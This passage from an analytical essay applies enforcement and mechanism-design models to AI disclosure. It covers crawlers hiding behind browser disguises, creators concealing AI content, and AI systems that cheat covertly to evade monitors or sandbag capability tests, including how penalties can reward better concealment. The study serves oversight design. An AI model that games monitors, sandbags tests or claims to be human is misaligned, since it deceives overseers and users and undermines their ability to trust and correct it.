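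Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, adds that offenders can spend money to reduce their chance of getting caught. Because of this spending, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

In the earlier example, hiding is worth 100, declaring is worth 40 and the chance of detection is 20%. Suppose the bot's operator can also spend 30 on a better disguise that lowers the chance of detection to 5%. An agent that is caught still earns nothing. The table shows the average value of each choice.

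| Fine (F) | Hide without the disguise | Hide with the disguise | Declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 200 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| 500 | −20 | 40 | 40 |

If the operator could not buy the disguise, a fine of 200 would make declaring as good as hiding. Since the disguise is available, the operator responds to that fine by buying it and still earns 55. The fine has to reach 500 before declaring is as good as hiding. At fines between 100 and 500, the operator spends 30 on a disguise that benefits nobody else, and the authority catches the operator a quarter as often.

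A high enough fine still works in this example, but the operator may not be able to pay it. Kaplow and Shavell cap the fine at what the offender owns, so an operator with assets of 300 would keep hiding however high the official maximum was. Raising the value of declaring from 40 to 55 would have the same effect as raising the fine from 200 to 500, without giving the operator more reason to buy a disguise.

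Malik's argument applies better to crawlers and browsing agents than to sales chatbots. A crawler's operator can buy home internet addresses or pay a company that specialises in getting past filters. A chatbot's operator can conceal that it is automated by leaving out the disclosure, and spending more may not make the chatbot much harder for a customer to recognise.

### Charging less to those who come forward

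Kaplow and Shavell ask what happens when offenders can report themselves. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines a share q of the population at random. Anyone it catches pays F. Anyone who reports the act first pays a smaller amount, r, and avoids examination. Offenders who care only about the average outcome report themselves if

r ≤ qF

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people commit the act, the authority examines 10% of the population, and the fine is 1,000. An offender then pays 100 on average. If the authority offers to accept 100 from anyone who comes forward, the act still costs 100, so the same 300 people commit it. But all of them report it (a charge of 99 would make reporting cheaper than staying silent), and the authority only has to examine 10% of the other 700. It carries out 70 examinations instead of 100 and deters just as many people.

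Risk-averse people also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of facing a possible large fine. A company that worries about lawsuits might therefore agree to pay somewhat more than the average penalty.

The fee that a website charges a declared crawler works like r. If a hidden crawler has a 10% chance of a 500 penalty and keeps the pages it has copied even if caught, its operator will declare it and pay a fee of up to 50 plus whatever hiding would have cost. Blocking declared crawlers has the same effect as charging them the full value of the visit. If that value is 100, the operator will hide the crawler as long as hiding costs less than 50.

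This result is hard to apply to bots mainly because Kaplow and Shavell assume a single authority that sets both amounts and so can always keep r below qF. For crawlers, a legislature sets the fine, but each website decides how to treat those that declare themselves. For the loan chatbot in the trial by Luo and colleagues, r was the business lost when customers learned that they were talking to a machine, which no authority could set. A legislature that raises F therefore cannot be sure that r will stay below qF. Warner's bill is unusual because it would limit what large platforms can charge registered agents.

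Kaplow and Shavell's basic model also assumes that examinations are always accurate, which bot detection isn't, though they consider errors later in the paper. A bigger difference is that people in their model report harmful acts, whereas being automated isn't harmful in itself. The logic of their model supports charging a crawler for the load it puts on a server, but not charging a harmless agent for declaring that it is automated.

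### A platform that orders creators to label AI content

Social media platforms come closer to that single authority, because they write the disclosure rule, run the detector and set the penalty. Meta and YouTube have had rules for labelling AI-generated content since 2024, while X, Reddit and Bluesky had no general requirement when Wu and colleagues wrote. Platforms may hide or remove content whose creators break the rules, but detectors are often less than 80% accurate.

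In the model by Wu and colleagues, each creator makes one piece of content, by hand or with AI, and shares the revenue with the platform. Content made by hand is worth 1. For AI content, five quantities matter:

- v, its value when viewers don't know that it is AI-made;
- f, the share of that value it keeps when it carries an AI label;
- β, the accuracy of the platform's detector;
- k, the trust discount, meaning the share of its labelled value that it keeps if the platform exposes the creator for concealing it;
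- p, the penalty for concealment.

A creator who labels AI content earns fv. One who conceals it earns v if the detector misses it, and fkv − p if the detector catches it. The creator's share of the revenue and the cost of making the content are the same in both cases, so they cancel out. Concealing is better when

(1 − β)v + β(fkv − p) > fv

Moving the terms with f to one side gives

(1 − β)v − βp > fv(1 − kβ)

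and therefore

f < ((1 − β)v − βp) / (v(1 − kβ))

Creators whose audiences dislike AI have a low f, so they are the ones who conceal. With β = 0.6, k = 0.8 and v = 1, creators conceal when f is below 0.77 if there is no penalty, and when it is below 0.54 if the penalty is 0.2. A creator whose labelled content keeps 60% of its value (f = 0.6) earns 0.6 by labelling. Concealing earns 0.69 without the penalty and 0.57 with it, so the penalty makes labelling the better choice.

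If k = 0, an exposed creator loses all revenue, and the condition reduces to the inequality for free concealment. Declaring is worth D = fv and hiding is worth H = v, where f was about 0.2 in the loan-renewal trial and about 0.89 in the freight trial. Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is right more than half the time, but the formula also works for weaker detectors. With a 20% chance of detection and k = 0.8, declaring becomes the better choice when the penalty reaches 26% of the profit from hiding for the freight bot and 315% for the loan bot.

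### Why the best penalty falls to zero

The cutoff compares only concealing with labelling, but creators can also stop using AI. The table covers all three choices, using the formulas of Wu and colleagues for a platform that takes 30% of revenue, with β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. Making content costs a creator 0.5 by hand and 0.25 with AI.

| Value of AI content (v) | Most profitable penalty for the platform | Penalty that would end concealment | Creators who work by hand | Creators who conceal AI | Creators who label AI |
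|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI content is worth the same as human work, the platform sets the penalty just high enough to stop concealment. When it is worth 1.6 times as much, the platform tolerates some concealment. When it is worth twice as much, the platform drops the penalty, and most creators conceal their use of AI.

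The platform and the creator share the same revenue, so without a penalty, a creator who uses AI conceals it exactly when doing so also earns the platform more. The platform can still gain from a penalty on concealment because it encourages some creators who use AI only to save money to go back to working by hand. The platform prefers this because it doesn't pay for production. But at v = 2, even a penalty of 0.31 would bring back only 3% of creators. It would mainly make others label their content, which viewers would then value less.

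The platform in this model maximises its own profit. In the first row of the table, it earns about 5% more with the disclosure rule than with the detector alone, but creators as a group earn about 11% less. In the last row, the platform would earn about 7% more without the rule. Wu and colleagues show that a disclosure rule always reduces both creators' total profit and the amount of unlabelled AI content that viewers see. The rule improves the average quality of content only if AI content is worse than human work.

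Once some creators conceal their use of AI, a more accurate detector also lowers the platform's profit. A regulator that wants viewers to know what is AI-made therefore can't count on the platform to set a sufficient penalty or improve its detector, even if the platform's rule sounds strict.

This conflict of interest should also apply to any marketplace that takes a commission on what hidden bots sell. It doesn't apply to a news site that earns nothing from the crawlers that copy its articles, because exposing them loses it no revenue. The model also assumes that people wrongly flagged as using AI can clear their names through a free appeal. In reality, appeals take time and may fail, which is a reason to be more careful with penalties than the model suggests.

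### When a penalty favours better hiding

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models misbehaviour by AI systems during training, not whether they declare that they are automated. But it distinguishes breaking a rule openly from breaking it in secret, a choice that operators also face.

In Hochberg's model, an AI system receives tasks, some of which are impossible. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that a task can't be solved. Successful cheating earns a reward of 1, which the developer withholds if a monitor detects the cheating. Let a be the chance that the monitor detects open cheating, b the chance that it detects concealed cheating, and c the cost of concealment. Concealed cheating then pays more than open cheating when

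a − b > c

Suppose the reward is 1, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and concealment lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1. Ignoring other factors, the expected payoff is 0.1 for open cheating and 0.7 for concealed cheating. If the developer adds a fine equal to the reward, these payoffs fall to −0.8 and 0.5, so the advantage of concealment grows from 0.6 to 1.3. On an impossible task, where giving up earns nothing, the fine would have to exceed 3.5 times the reward to make concealed cheating worse than giving up. A fine can deter concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than it wrongly flags honest behaviour.

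A penalty can restore honest work on tasks that the system is confident it can solve, because honest work then earns more than either kind of cheating. Cheating is mostly a problem on tasks that the system expects to fail, where it has no good honest option. An operator whose declared bot would be blocked everywhere is in a similar position.

Hochberg considers two alternatives to a penalty alone. The developer can remove the reward for cheating, for instance by repairing a flawed test so that only real solutions pass, which leaves the system nothing to gain from concealment. Or the developer can keep the penalty and also pay the system for truthfully reporting that a task can't be solved. In the example above, that payment has to exceed 0.7 if the system is sure that the task is impossible. It has to exceed 0.78 if the system thinks there is an even chance that the task is impossible, and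 the developer checks a fifth of all reports and pays nothing for false ones.

The timing of this reward may matter too. In some of Hochberg's simulations, a single neural network learned to handle all the tasks. When the reward began at the same time as the penalty, reports had not replaced concealed cheating by the end of training in about half the runs with one training method and in every run with another. This failure was rare when the reward was there from the start.

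Nobody has tested these conditions in the training of real language models, and the most relevant data don't show that penalties increase concealment. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs of coding models, with and without penalties from a deception detector. In 72% of runs without a penalty, the model's code scored more than 30 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on the test the model could see. This happened in only 14% of runs with the largest penalty. Penalties may therefore reduce misbehaviour in practice even when a monitor is imperfect.

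The comparison between open and concealed cheating is still useful for web crawlers. A crawler that ignores robots.txt under its own name cheats openly, and one that ignores it while posing as Chrome conceals the cheating. Suppose an operator loses $100 when its crawler is blocked, and a site always blocks the named crawler but recognises and blocks the disguised one only 20% of the time. The disguise saves the operator $80 on average, so the operator uses it if it costs less than that. A stricter response to named crawlers makes the disguise more valuable unless the site also gets better at recognising disguised crawlers.

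Hochberg's alternatives also have equivalents for web crawlers. Giving declared crawlers useful access is like paying for honest reports. Limiting every visitor to the same number of pages is like repairing the test, because a hidden crawler then gets no more pages than a declared one, even if the site is bad at detecting crawlers.

### Types that can be hidden but not counterfeited

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people to reveal what they privately know. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. In the paper's model, an agent can hide its ability to solve a hard problem, but it can't fake that ability if it lacks it.

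Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Any outcome a designer can achieve with complicated rules is also achievable with rules under which each agent does best by reporting its type truthfully and then following the designer's instruction. The rules must also deter an agent from lying about its type and then disobeying the resulting instruction.

In one example, a designer tests an agent and then decides what it may do, and a capable agent can sandbag, or deliberately do badly on the test. If more capable agents also have preferences closer to the designer's, the designer can do as well as if they had known each agent's type from the start. If more capable agents have preferences further from the designer's, testing is useless, because those agents will hide their abilities to avoid tighter restrictions. The designer then does best to give every agent the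 same permissions.

A cryptographic signature is one-sided in the same way. OpenAI can leave the signature off ChatGPT Agent's requests, but another company can't forge it. A site that treats signed agents better than unsigned ones gives agents a reason to sign. If the site uses signatures mainly to find agents it wants to restrict, those agents will stop signing, and the signatures will no longer help the site find them.

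Being automated doesn't have this structure when there is no proof of being human, because a bot can pass as a person and a person can easily claim to be a bot. So a site can't sort its visitors by asking what they are, unless bots and people each prefer the treatment they get for answering truthfully. With personhood credentials, a person can still hide being human, but a bot can't fake it as long as nobody lends or sells a credential.

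Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to the rules in advance, but websites and their network companies often don't. Cloudflare, for example, stopped admitting verified bots by default. An operator who expects such changes has less reason to identify its agent now, because it can't take the information back if the site's policy gets worse. A contract guaranteeing access for a year would fit the model's assumption better than a setting the site can change at any time.

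The model, which is still in preliminary draft, also lets the designer adjust an agent's rewards. In some of its examples the reward is just a number used in training, so the designer can change it without giving anything up. A site that rewards an operator has to give up something, such as server capacity or the chance to sell a licence, so it can't simply offer whatever reward would get every operator to tell the truth.

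### Whether AI agents respond to incentives

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual incentives work on AI agents. Bonuses and penalties influence human employees because people care about their own interests, and an AI agent arguably has none. A developer could try to give it some, but an agent that cared about its own money might put that ahead of its user's interests, creating the conflict of interest that the law on agents and their principals is meant to prevent.

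Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches themselves at shareholders' expense has the wrong motivation, but a customer service bot that gives false information about a company's policy may just be unable to handle an unfamiliar question, which incentives won't fix.

Most disclosure rules are aimed at operators, so it matters less whether an AI agent itself cares about penalties. A lender that hides its use of a chatbot to sell more loans cares about money, and a large enough expected fine can change its decision. The models of voluntary disclosure, law enforcement and platform labelling all describe people or companies making this sort of choice, so they don't depend on an AI agent caring about anything.

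Kolt's objection matters more when an AI model claims to be human without being instructed to, as most models did in Wynne's test. A fine can't deter the model directly, but it can lead the operator to add an instruction, test the bot or choose a more honest model, and lead the developer to train the model differently.

Training rewards are a partial exception to Kolt's objection, since they shape what a model does whether or not it has interests. Bergemann and colleagues accept that an AI system's "preferences" may be no more than a convenient description of consistent behaviour. Their mathematics works as long as the behaviour is consistent. In the *RealityTest* study, however, models' honesty about being AI depended heavily on how the question was worded, so rewarding honesty in general may not produce an honest answer every time.
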